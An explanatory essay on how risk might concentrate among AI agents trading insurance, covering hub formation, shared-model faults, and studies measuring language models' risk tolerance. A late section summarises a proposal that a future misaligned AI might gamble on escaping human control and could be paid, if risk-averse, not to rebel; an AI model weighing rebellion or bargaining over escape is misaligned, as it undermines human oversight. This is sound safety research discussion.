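The loser can be a different agent each time, so this mechanism does not need a permanent hub. The theorem assumes agents can lose any amount, so it doesn't cover bankruptcy. Lauzier and colleagues expect risk-seeking agents to take on more risk until they reach either the best outcome or ruin, but leave a full analysis to later work. Their example is Nick Leeson, a derivatives trader who was losing money in 1995 and kept gambling until he ruined Barings Bank.

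Risk-seeking agents may also increase the total amount of risk. In *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures*, Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2024) analysed a fund manager who invests for a group and divides the proceeds among its members. A manager acting for risk-seeking clients tends to put more of the fund into risky assets than one acting for cautious clients.

Some of this could apply even to AI agents that nobody designed to gamble. People are often risk-seeking when they face losses, and Lauzier and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants facing losses preferred gambling to sharing. An agent with almost no capital can also act like a risk-seeker on its owner's behalf, since the owner keeps any gains and can't lose much more.

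### Why many agents might use the same hub

A fragile agent with a few clients is a problem only for those clients. It becomes a hub if many agents choose it as a partner. In economists' models where firms choose their own partners, hubs form for reasons other than risk tolerance.

*Intermediation and Voluntary Exposure to Counterparty Risk* (Farboodi, 2023) models banks that borrow from and lend to one another, where each wants to earn the margin that goes to intermediaries. They form a core-periphery network, in which a few banks have many connections and most have only a few. A bank that inserts itself into a chain of loans gets a larger share of the gains but makes the total smaller. Banks with risky investments "overconnect" and take on too much counterparty risk, while banks that mainly supply funds end up with too few connections.

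An AI agent could seek the same kind of margin in insurance. It could sell the warehouse cover for $600 a week and buy identical cover from a reinsurer for $550. It would keep the $50 difference and bear no risk from late deliveries, as long as the reinsurer paid. With a thousand such contracts it would earn $50,000 a week, but if the reinsurer failed, it would have to pay every claim itself. Even a quite cautious agent could become a hub this way, because its exposure to the reinsurer would be easy to underestimate.

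*Entry and Exit in OTC Derivatives Markets* (Atkeson, Eisfeldt and Weill, 2015) studies banks that trade derivatives directly with each other instead of on an exchange. All the banks have the same trading technology, yet they sort themselves into customers and dealers, which trade with many others to earn a margin. More banks become dealers than would be best for the market as a whole. After a large shock, too many dealers may also leave. Customers can therefore lose their source of new cover even without a default.

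*The Market for OTC Derivatives*, an earlier paper by Atkeson, Eisfeldt and Weill, gives two reasons why some large banks become dealers and medium-sized ones become customers, even though they all have the same technology. Entering the market has a fixed cost, and each bank limits how large a position its traders may take.

These models support only part of the second view. They suggest that hubs are likely to form, but the dealers in Atkeson and colleagues' work are large banks, not companies with almost no assets. In Farboodi's model, by contrast, the banks with too many connections are the ones with risky investments. A market of AI agents could resemble either. If agents are cheap to set up and clients mostly compare prices, small sellers with little capital could compete to be intermediaries much more easily than a small bank could.

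### When informed buyers can prevent it

Buyers who know that a seller is weak can pay it less or insist on more capital. Greenspan relied on this when he expected buyers of credit protection to police the sellers. It works well in the simplest version of the five-agent example. If the four clients know that the hub has $60,000 and no other business, they can take at least $1,170 off the premium. This discount cancels the owner's gain from limited liability, so the hub no longer benefits from having little capital. Cautious clients would demand a larger discount, because claims go unpaid in their worst periods.

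To stop a hub from overselling, the price of its contracts has to depend on how many it has sold in total. A discount alone is not enough. Buyers in Acharya and Bisin's model already paid very little for contracts that were 98% worthless, and the overselling continued. Suppose instead that buyers can see that a seller with ten units has issued 20 contracts. They will pay only half as much for each, so the seller stops at ten, because selling 20 would earn it no more and expose it to the cost of default. Acharya and Bisin prove more generally that if everyone can see all trades, competition leads to an outcome that no planner could improve using the same contracts.

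For a chain of insurers, this requires a lot of information. A price based on the seller's own sales is enough only if no agent both buys and sells the same kind of cover, and an insurer that buys reinsurance does both. Its clients also need to know what the reinsurer has promised to others, who has reinsured the reinsurer, and so on. AI agents might process this information faster than people could, but only if the sellers disclose it. Collateral can reduce the problem where they don't, although Acharya and Bisin find that it does not remove it.

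Buyers also need to care about the outcomes in which the hub fails. A warehouse agent that ignores events with a less than 1% chance of happening would object to a hub with $60,000 of capital and a 6.7% chance of default. But if the hub had slightly more than $93,000, its chance of default would be below 1%, and the agent would pay nothing extra for a safer hub, however large the unpaid claims might be.

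## The view that likeness among agents matters more than hubs

The views described so far, that risk flows to strong agents or to weak ones, depend on who holds the contracts. How alike the agents are may matter more, because no contract between them can remove a loss they all suffer at once. The statistics behind this view are simple and solid, but how alike agents really are is much less certain, and experiments so far have given mixed results.

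### Why adding agents stops helping

Pooling works because unrelated losses partly cancel out. The more correlated the losses are, the less they cancel. Correlation is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always move in step.

Suppose n agents each face a loss with standard deviation σ, and every pair of losses has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

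σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but raises the second towards ρσ². The standard deviation of the average loss therefore never falls below √ρ times σ. The table gives this standard deviation as a multiple of σ.

| Number of agents | Independent losses | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
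| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents spread risk only about as well as five independent ones, and another 9,900 agents hardly help.

A correlation of 0.2 can also come from a rare failure that hits every retailer at once. Suppose 100 retailers use warehouse agents built on the same model. In 1% of weeks, a faulty update makes every agent book a carrier that never turns up. In other weeks, each retailer's delivery has an independent 4% chance of being late. Overall, each retailer still has about a 5% chance of a late delivery, as in the original example, and the correlation between any two retailers is about 0.2. Usually about four deliveries are late, but in a bad week all 100 are. A year of records has a 59% chance of containing no bad week, so an insurer could easily conclude that the losses are independent.

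### A fault in a shared model

The Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, state this as a theorem about AI agents. They divide each agent's loss into a common part, which hits every agent if the shared model fails, and a part specific to that agent. As the number of agents grows, the agent-specific parts average out but the common part does not.

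They measure the result with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose a faulty update has a 0.5% chance each week of costing every retailer $10,000, and each retailer's unrelated losses average $450. The fault then accounts for half of the worst 1% of weeks. With many retailers, the expected shortfall per retailer approaches:

(0.5% ÷ 1%) × $10,000 + $450 = $5,450

The average loss is only $500, and without the fault the expected shortfall would approach $450. Increasing the number of retailers from a thousand to a million would not reduce the risk.

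The theorem assumes a common fault, so it can't show how likely or costly one would be. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, say that none comes from a real deployment or market, and call estimating them the central open problem. Their paper is also preliminary.

They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. But adding a second model might help less than expected. If half the retailers in the example switched to another model with equally likely but unrelated faults, the largest possible loss from one fault would halve, while the chance of some fault would roughly double. The expected shortfall would stay at $5,450 with two models and fall to about $3,000 with four.

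Using different models may not prevent risk concentration if agents copy each other. In a second theorem, every agent has its own model and independent losses, but also passes on a share λ of the others' average loss, for example by reacting to what they do. This multiplies the average loss by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is fixed, losses are larger but not riskier, since the average across many agents is still predictable. Risk increases if λ rises under stress. If agents ignore each other in calm weeks and pass on half in bad ones, an average loss of $500 becomes $1,000 for everyone at once, and adding agents does not prevent this increase.

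Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested. If the conjecture is right, regulators would need to encourage a variety of models and also separate agents into groups that don't react to the same conditions.

### Sharing risk can make agents alike

Contracts can make agents' losses alike even when their models differ. After an efficient trade of the kind Borch described, all the agents' losses rise and fall together.

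Suppose two agents each have $90,000 of capital and face an independent loss that is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000. Without sharing losses, each agent fails 10% of the time, and both fail 1% of the time. If they split their combined loss equally, they fail only when it exceeds $180,000, which happens 2% of the time. Sharing therefore cuts each agent's chance of failure to a fifth of what it was but doubles the chance that both fail.

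*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that financial institutions face this trade-off. If a joint failure adds costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount can be arbitrarily low. The paper extends this analysis to insurance between banks. In the two-agent example, sharing does more harm than good only if a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. That seems unlikely for two furniture retailers, but less so for the two largest insurers in a market.

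The result also depends on the kind of loss. Suppose each agent instead has a 10% chance of losing $100,000, and only $40,000 of capital. Half of one loss is enough to ruin either agent, so when they share losses, a loss to one ruins both, and each agent's chance of failing rises from 10% to 19%.

These two agents would refuse to share, but private and public interests do not always agree. In *Diversification disasters*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) found that firms can diversify more than is good for society, depending critically on how the risks are distributed. In their model, society does best with less sharing and a lower chance of massive collapses. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny are more optimistic. In their model of shadow banking (lending by firms that aren't ordinary banks), firms that diversify also take on more of the risk that everyone shares, yet the system is stable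 and beneficial as long as people have rational expectations.

Firms may also choose partners that already resemble them. Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2021) found in *Systemic Risk Shifting in Financial Networks* that German banks were more likely to be financially connected to each other when they faced similar risks, although one would expect a bank to prefer partners with different risks. They attribute this to risk shifting, which relies on limited liability. If a bank's partner fails only when the bank itself is bankrupt, the bank's creditors bear the resulting loss, while its owners do not.

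An AI agent acting for a thinly capitalised company could have the same incentive. It might accept cheap cover from an insurer that uses the same model, because the insurer would be most likely to fail when the company had nothing left to lose. The German pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove that banks choose partners for this reason.

### Do copies of a model make the same choices?

Agents that share a model do not always make the same decisions. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated investment fund. Thirty of its 50 investors choose between withdrawing one dollar now and waiting for a return of up to two dollars. To pay out a dollar early, the fund must sell $1.25 of assets, so each withdrawal hurts the investors who wait.

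The return from waiting also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, every investor should withdraw, and above 0.77, every investor should wait. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used Q-learning, a simple method in which an algorithm keeps a score for each action and updates it by trial and error, here over 500,000 rounds. The second kind were copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which each received the same written description in a separate request.

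Both kinds of agent behaved as theory predicts when the right choice was clear. In the middle range, the Q-learners all withdrew below a strength of about 0.56 and all waited above it. The copies of DeepSeek R1 split, with some expecting the others to wait and some expecting them to withdraw, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum. Tiny numerical differences between requests apparently led the same model to different conclusions.

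The researchers then made the investments pay either the full return or nothing, with the same average as before. The language model investors calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as they had without the risk. The Q-learners began withdrawing even when the investments were so strong that waiting was better whatever the others did. Each default lowered their score for waiting, and once they stopped waiting they had few chances to learn that it usually paid. This excess withdrawal disappeared, at least during the simulation, when investors recovered 75 cents after a default instead of nothing. Insurance agents trained by trial and error could similarly all stop selling cover after a few large claims.

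In another version, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. The language model investors now all reasoned in the same way, and decided to withdraw if their estimate was below a common cutoff. At a strength of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 waited, but only because their estimates differed. Their reasoning had varied when their prompts were identical, so it is hard to predict how alike agents will be just from knowing which model they use.

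Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that the large effect of AI design is "a new form of model risk". Anand and colleagues tested only one language model and left the study of markets that mix different kinds of AI to later work.

Agents can also disagree in normal times and still make the same mistake in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish an agent's forecast from its representation, the features it uses to describe the market. Two warehouse agents that weigh traffic and weather differently might disagree about most deliveries, but if neither has a feature for the port, neither will foresee the effects of the port closing.

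Qiu and Han derive an upper limit on how far two agents' forecasts can differ on average. The limit falls as the agents' representations become more alike, but it also depends on how differently they weigh the features, so agents with similar representations can still disagree. Qiu and Han designed a simulated market to compare groups of agents that have the same forecast overlap but differ in how similar their representations are. They hypothesise that similar representations lead agents to build up large positions while markets are calm and then sell together after a shock. If so, a regulator who only checked how often agents' forecasts agreed would miss the danger.

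### Following the crowd

Agents could also become alike by imitation. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, which is when traders ignore their own information and follow the market. They replaced the original 32 finance professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Lee also co-wrote the theorems about shared models.

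Each trader in the experiment gets a private signal, correct 70% of the time, about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100. Traders also see the price and all earlier trades, then buy, sell or do nothing. The models followed their own signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signal, they usually traded against the crowd.

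This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it was partly the result of a mistake. In one case, four of the previous six traders had bought, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 30 given a bad signal. With the earlier trades taken into account, the asset was worth 83, more than the price of 62, so the model should have bought even with a bad signal.

In slides from June 2026, Hansen and Lee report that the models began to herd when given guidance on how to maximise profit. In one version, trades that ignored the signal rose from zero to 59% of decisions, and most of them followed the market. A firm that deploys trading agents would probably give them similar guidance, so the low rate of herding may not last. The four models are also several generations old.

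The signals' labels mattered too. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded in the wrong direction. The models shared this error without imitating each other, presumably because they had all learned the usual meaning of the colours.

Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to study many traders relying on the same model. Their experiment gave traders separate signals, so traders who followed their own signals stayed different from one another. If a thousand agents use the same model to read the same news, they may all form the same private opinion and trade alike without observing each other's trades.

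*Fin-Bias* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It measured how closely language models' stock recommendations matched those of human analysts. When the prompt included the analysts' ratings, many models had average scores above 90%. Without the ratings, proprietary models such as GPT-5 still scored from the mid-80s to the low 90s. Some of the agreement may be just because models and analysts drew the same sensible conclusion from the same facts.

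The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also finds evidence on both sides, including a simulated market where similar prompts produced correlated trading. None of the studies it reviewed applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore just an example, and the true figure for AI agents could be much higher or lower.

### When a hub insures a shared risk

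Agents that are alike may have no use for a hub. If five agents have equal risk tolerance, the sharing rule gives each of them 20% of the pool. If they also always suffer the same loss, each agent's share equals the loss it would have had anyway, so they have no reason to trade. The kind of hub that Borch's theorem predicts requires agents that differ. But agents that share a model can still differ in how much risk they accept, if their owners' instructions change their behaviour.

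Suppose they do, and one insurer covers 200 retailers on the terms of the warehouse example. It has $500,000 of capital and collects $120,000 a week in premiums. Half of the retailers use the model with the faulty update, and the other half use a different model whose errors are independent. In the week of the fault, the insurer owes $1 million to the first group and about $50,000 to the second. It can pay only 59% of each claim, so the hub passes some of the losses from the faulty model to retailers that never used it.

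Two separate insurers, each holding half the money and covering one group of clients, would have protected the second group completely. But the first group would have received only 31% of what it was owed, and total payments would have been about $360,000 instead of $620,000. So the hub makes better use of the available capital in a crisis, but at the expense of clients who would otherwise have been safe. Any further damage would depend on how the unpaid claims affected other firms.

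Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2018) warned in *Firebreaks and Risk-Shifting in Financial Networks*, an earlier presentation of their work, that shared risks could cause simultaneous losses which financial links then spread, and that policymakers tended to treat the two problems as independent. The remedies also differ. More varied models would not save an insurer with too little capital for ordinary claims. The insurer in this example would need $930,000 of capital, almost twice what it has, to survive a fault in just one model.

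The insurer might also use the faulty model to decide how much capital to hold, and overlook the danger for the same reason as its clients. If it recognised the danger, it could refuse to cover faults in widely used models. It would then survive the bad week, and the 100 affected retailers would bear the whole $1 million themselves. The gap in cover that Leung and colleagues found suggests that real insurers are already wary of such risks.

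## Do AI agents differ in risk tolerance, and do the boldest last?

The sharing rule produces a hub only if some agents tolerate much more risk than others, and the hub lasts only if the risks it takes don't ruin it. Several research groups have measured how much language models differ in risk tolerance, mostly by offering them gambles. Whether bold agents last can so far be judged only from theory and arithmetic.

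### Fifty models, five tests

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tests that economists use on people, and ran each one 100 times per model. One test asked the model to rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In another, the model could bet any amount up to $10, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet earns about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet all $10.

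Average ratings covered almost the whole range, from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.1 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. In the betting test, some models always staked everything while others staked little or nothing. The models' rankings were fairly stable. When models split money between shares and government bonds, their ranks at ordinary stakes explained 73% of the variation in ranks at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. In two other tests, the figure was between 45% and 64%.

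Ouyang and colleagues also studied alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. They trained five models on 178 example conversations that favoured harmless, helpful and honest answers. Mistral-7B's average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Even when the researchers told it to love risk, the aligned Mistral bet nothing, while the original version bet $8.16.

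Mistral started with few safeguards, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already aligned heavily, barely changed. Some aligned models also became reluctant to name any level of risk, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to answer. Among existing models, a published safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in how they ranked on the 0-to-10 question.

### Reasoning models and the average payoff

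In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary risk-neutral chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the options were worded as gains or losses, and the explanation they asked for.

The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the risk-neutral chooser. These included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. A comparison of pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training suggests that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the split.

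Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the choices, and the part that measures attitude to risk was similar in both groups, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that a model is cautious. The conversational models differed mainly in being less consistent, and they often changed their answer when the same two options appeared in a different order. An insurer built on such a model might quote different prices for the same risk.

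Insurers also have to infer the odds from past claims, but most tests state them. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. All the leading models' choices moved away from those of a risk-neutral chooser, moderately for the reasoning models and a lot for the conversational ones.

### Twelve estimates of risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put a number on each model's attitude. Twelve models chose between pairs of portfolios, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. A model had to answer with a single token (a unit of text, here the letter A or B). Buchanan and Foster assumed that it scores each portfolio as:

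μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

A model with a β of zero is risk-neutral, and a model with a higher β requires more return for the same risk. For the seven open models, the researchers could read the strength of each preference from the model's internal scores. For the other five, they estimated it mostly from repeated answers.

All twelve estimates were positive, so every model was risk-averse. The table converts these estimates into rough dollar tolerances, using Smith's approximation for the cost of risk and assuming a portfolio of $100,000.

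| Model | β | Approximate risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | $165,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | $150,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | $125,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | $125,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | $125,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | $110,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | $105,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | $100,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | $70,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | $65,000 |
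| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | $55,000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | $45,000 |

These differences are large enough to affect how models share losses and choose investments. If Qwen3-8B and Ministral shared a pool of losses under the sharing rule, Qwen3-8B would take nearly four-fifths. The first eight models in the table would choose a portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation over one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. The last four would choose the safer portfolio.

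But the numbers depend heavily on how the choice is presented. When Buchanan and Foster put the same figures in a compact table instead of sentences, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious model to almost risk-neutral, with a β of 0.0002. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, so they understood the task, but their preferences were much less stable when they had to trade return against risk.

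### Why the studies disagree

One study found that models vary widely in risk tolerance, another that reasoning models are close to risk-neutral, and a third that every model it tested was risk-averse. The studies measured different things. Ge and colleagues looked at how closely a model's choices matched risk-neutral ones, while Buchanan and Foster estimated how much return a model would give up for safety.

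Buchanan and Foster also made the models answer with a single letter, so the models couldn't first work out an average in writing. When four of the small models were allowed to explain their reasoning first, β fell for the two most cautious and rose for the other two. The ratio of the highest β to the lowest fell from 3.7 to 2.5, but none of the four became risk-neutral, so asking a model to reason evidently has a different effect from training it to reason.

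The age of the models probably explains much of the rest. Ouyang and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, many of them small. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to five generations of OpenAI models. Each model chose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, and the paper estimated the sure amount that the model treated as equal to the gamble. Among full-size models, this was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 result counts as perfectly risk-neutral on the paper's measure.

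Anthropic's recent models don't fit this trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than its rivals, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Opus 5's valuation was also less stable, shifting by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time. The valuations of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't shift. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the leading models may be moving towards two extremes, either rigidly risk-neutral or so cautious that they refuse to choose.

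A market of those two types would have obvious buyers and sellers of insurance, but which sellers would become hubs is harder to predict. If the sellers were all exactly risk-neutral, they would need no payment beyond the expected loss to take on risk. Every division of losses among them would then be equally efficient, and small differences in fees or forecasts would decide who held the risk.

Sellers that are nearly risk-neutral could still divide the risk very unevenly. Under the sharing rule, an agent with a tolerance of $10 million takes ten times as much as one with a tolerance of $1 million. Yet on the warehouse policy, with its 5% chance of a $10,000 loss, the more tolerant agent would need only about 24 cents above the average loss, and the other about $2.40. A test with 20 game tokens can't detect a difference that small.

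### What a lottery says about a trade

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, checked whether such tests predict behaviour elsewhere. They gave 54 models lottery choices and psychologists' surveys about risk, and asked them for advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. A separate model judged how risky each piece of advice was. Survey answers predicted the riskiness of a model's advice, but lottery choices did not. They found the same pattern in 547 people.

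One possible reason is that capable models treat a lottery as an arithmetic problem. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many recent models ignored the setting of a choice and just compared averages. A model could compare averages in a lottery and still recommend caution to someone thinking of leaving a job. Models may still have a general attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most models kept their position relative to one another across very different tasks, including steering a drone and allocating care to patients.

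The lottery tests have a more specific weakness when applied to agents that sell insurance. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently when a very bad outcome is very unlikely, which is the situation insurers usually face. An agent that values a coin toss correctly might still ignore a 1% chance of a storm.

A principal's instructions can also change a trading agent's risk tolerance. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With neutral prompts, the scores ranged only from 22.7 to 27.8. Prompting the lowest scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be aggressive raised its score to 44.6, and prompting it to be cautious lowered it to 15.9. For these models, a short instruction affected the score more than the choice of model did, in contrast to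 the aligned Mistral that refused to bet.

Wang and colleagues also warn against describing every model by a single number. The best of the many standard utility functions they tried predicted 94% of one model's choices but only 60% of a small reasoning model's. Guessing would get about half right.

### Who chooses an agent's attitude

A developer sets a model's default attitude to risk, often without intending to, as when alignment training makes it cautious. A principal can then change it with instructions or further training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and got 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. By their own standard errors, both targets lie slightly outside the margin of error, although they state that both lie within it. The differences hardly matter in practice.

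The training took less than an hour for the first target and two and a half hours for the second. An agent with a β of 0.0001 behaves as if it had a risk tolerance of about $5 million while it manages $100,000. A firm can therefore train an agent in an afternoon to have a large insurer's attitude to risk, even though the agent lacks a large insurer's capital. However, this result comes from portfolio choices with one-letter answers, and nobody has shown that the attitude would last through a long series of negotiations.

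Some firms would have good reason to want bold agents. A company with a thousand agents in unrelated businesses can absorb the failure of any one of them, so it may want each to be nearly risk-neutral. Smith made a similar argument about companies with many shareholders.

Others would gain from a bold agent at someone else's expense. Suppose a firm runs an agent with investors' money and keeps 20% of any profit. On a fair coin toss for $1,000, the firm and its investors together break even on average. The firm gets $200 if the agent wins and pays nothing if it loses, so it gains an average of $100 at the investors' expense. On a toss for $10,000, it gains an average of $1,000. Limited liability adds to the temptation to take risks, because an owner with little to lose can undercut other insurers. Clients might want to avoid such an agent, but they can't see its training in the contract, and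 a seller could submit a more cautious version for testing.

### Training AIs to be careful with their own money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AI systems to be cautious, for a different reason. A future AI with goals its developers never intended might gamble on escaping human control. The essay argues that people could pay a sufficiently risk-averse AI not to try. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, the same attitude that gives the simple sharing rule.

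In the essay's main example, the AI has a risk tolerance of $100. It estimates a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it almost unlimited wealth, and a 51% chance that people would honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough to make cooperation the better choice, because the AI gains little from money beyond the first few hundred dollars. With a tolerance of $1 million, the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, which the essay still describes as affordable for a very capable AI.

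These two AIs are both risk-averse in the essay's sense, but they would charge very different prices for insurance if they traded for themselves. The one with a tolerance of $100 would demand about $9,700 to cover the furniture delivery, almost the full $10,000 it might have to pay. The one with a tolerance of $1 million would accept about $502, so it is the only one of the two that would sell any insurance.

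The proposal also concerns the AI's own resources, not its principal's. According to the essay, a principal could still get risk-neutral decisions by structuring the AI's pay to encourage them, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious with their own savings. An AI trained this way could be cautious with its wages and bold with its principal's capital. The proposal might make a rebellion less likely, but it wouldn't stop the AI from becoming an overextended hub.

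Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether such training works. They taught the open model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then offered it gambles with astronomical stakes. It chose the safe option 2.45% of the time before training and 65%, 67% or 46% of the time afterwards, depending on the training method. Its score on a test of general knowledge did not fall significantly. The researchers found similar effects in four other models.

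These rates are still low for a failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that took the safe option 67% of the time would resist five temptations in a row only about 14% of the time. The caution also partly carried over to money the model handled for a user, so developers might find it hard to train an AI to be careful with its own money without affecting how it handles a user's. That side effect could be useful in an insurance market.

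### Which agents survive repeated bets

Suppose an agent can make the same bet every round. It wins 60% of the time, and a win pays as much as a loss costs. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, its long-run growth rate per round is:

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when an agent stakes 20% of its money, which is the difference between its chances of winning and losing. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. Above about 39%, the growth rate is negative even though every bet is favourable. In a typical ten rounds, with six wins and four losses, an agent that stakes 20% each time ends up 22% richer. One that stakes 60% loses more than half its money, because each loss removes 60% of what it has.

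The table follows agents that start with $1,000:

| Share of wealth staked | Long-run growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2% | $7,490 | $50,500 |
| 60% | −8% | $0.21 | $84 million |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 | $83 billion |

The averages in the last column come from a few very lucky agents. A risk-neutral agent maximizes only that average, so it would stake everything each time. This is a practical problem for models that choose by average payoff, because a rule that looks sensible for a single gamble will almost certainly ruin an agent that repeatedly applies it to its whole wealth.

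Risk tolerance is therefore dangerous only when it is high relative to the agent's wealth. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion stakes about a fifth of its tolerance on this bet, however rich it is. The tolerant agent in the five-agent pool would stake about $32,000. If it had the $960,000 that Howard's rule implies, the stake would be just over 3% of its wealth. If it had only $60,000, the stake would be 54%, and two more losses than wins would bankrupt it. The chance of this ever happening is 44%. If the agent gets through the early rounds, its wealth grows and the same stake becomes much safer.

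Insurance is a more lopsided bet, with many small gains and a rare large loss. If all of an insurer's policies depend on the same port, the growth-maximising rule requires about $56,000 of capital for each $10,000 policy sold at $600. The warehouse insurer sells 20 of these policies with $50,000 of capital, which is less than the rule requires for one.

Models don't reliably use the Kelly stake, even when they can describe it. In *KellyBench* (2026), which tests how models manage money while betting on football, nearly every model discussed the rule in its reasoning, but many then bet fixed sums or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating a Kelly-based stake, but repeated formatting errors kept it from ever running the function. It ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on the Burnley–Luton match.

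Agents can go bankrupt without making large bets. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared four sets of betting rules using Llama 3.1 8B. Under the rules that caused the most bankruptcies, the model made the smallest average bets but kept playing after it lost. An operator that only capped the size of each trade could miss this pattern.

### What economic theory says about survival

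Agents in a market also compete with each other. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied investors who all save the same share of their wealth and divide it among assets that pay off in different outcomes. They proved that the investor whose wealth has the highest expected growth rate eventually holds almost all the wealth in the market. An investor who knows the true odds and follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth, therefore can't be driven out.

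Such an investor's risk tolerance equals its wealth, so the theorem favours neither the boldest agents nor the most cautious. An agent that followed Howard's rule of one-sixth would stake about 3% of its wealth and grow by 0.6% a round. It would survive, but its market share would shrink if another agent grew at 2%. An investor with a poor attitude to risk can also win if a mistaken forecast happens to move its bets closer to the best rule.

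Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) qualified this result by letting investors choose how much to save. If investors are equally patient, can buy and sell insurance against every outcome, and live in an economy whose total wealth stays within limits, their survival depends on how accurate their beliefs are, not on how risk-averse they are. An insurer that underestimates the risk of storms should then eventually lose out, however cautious it is.

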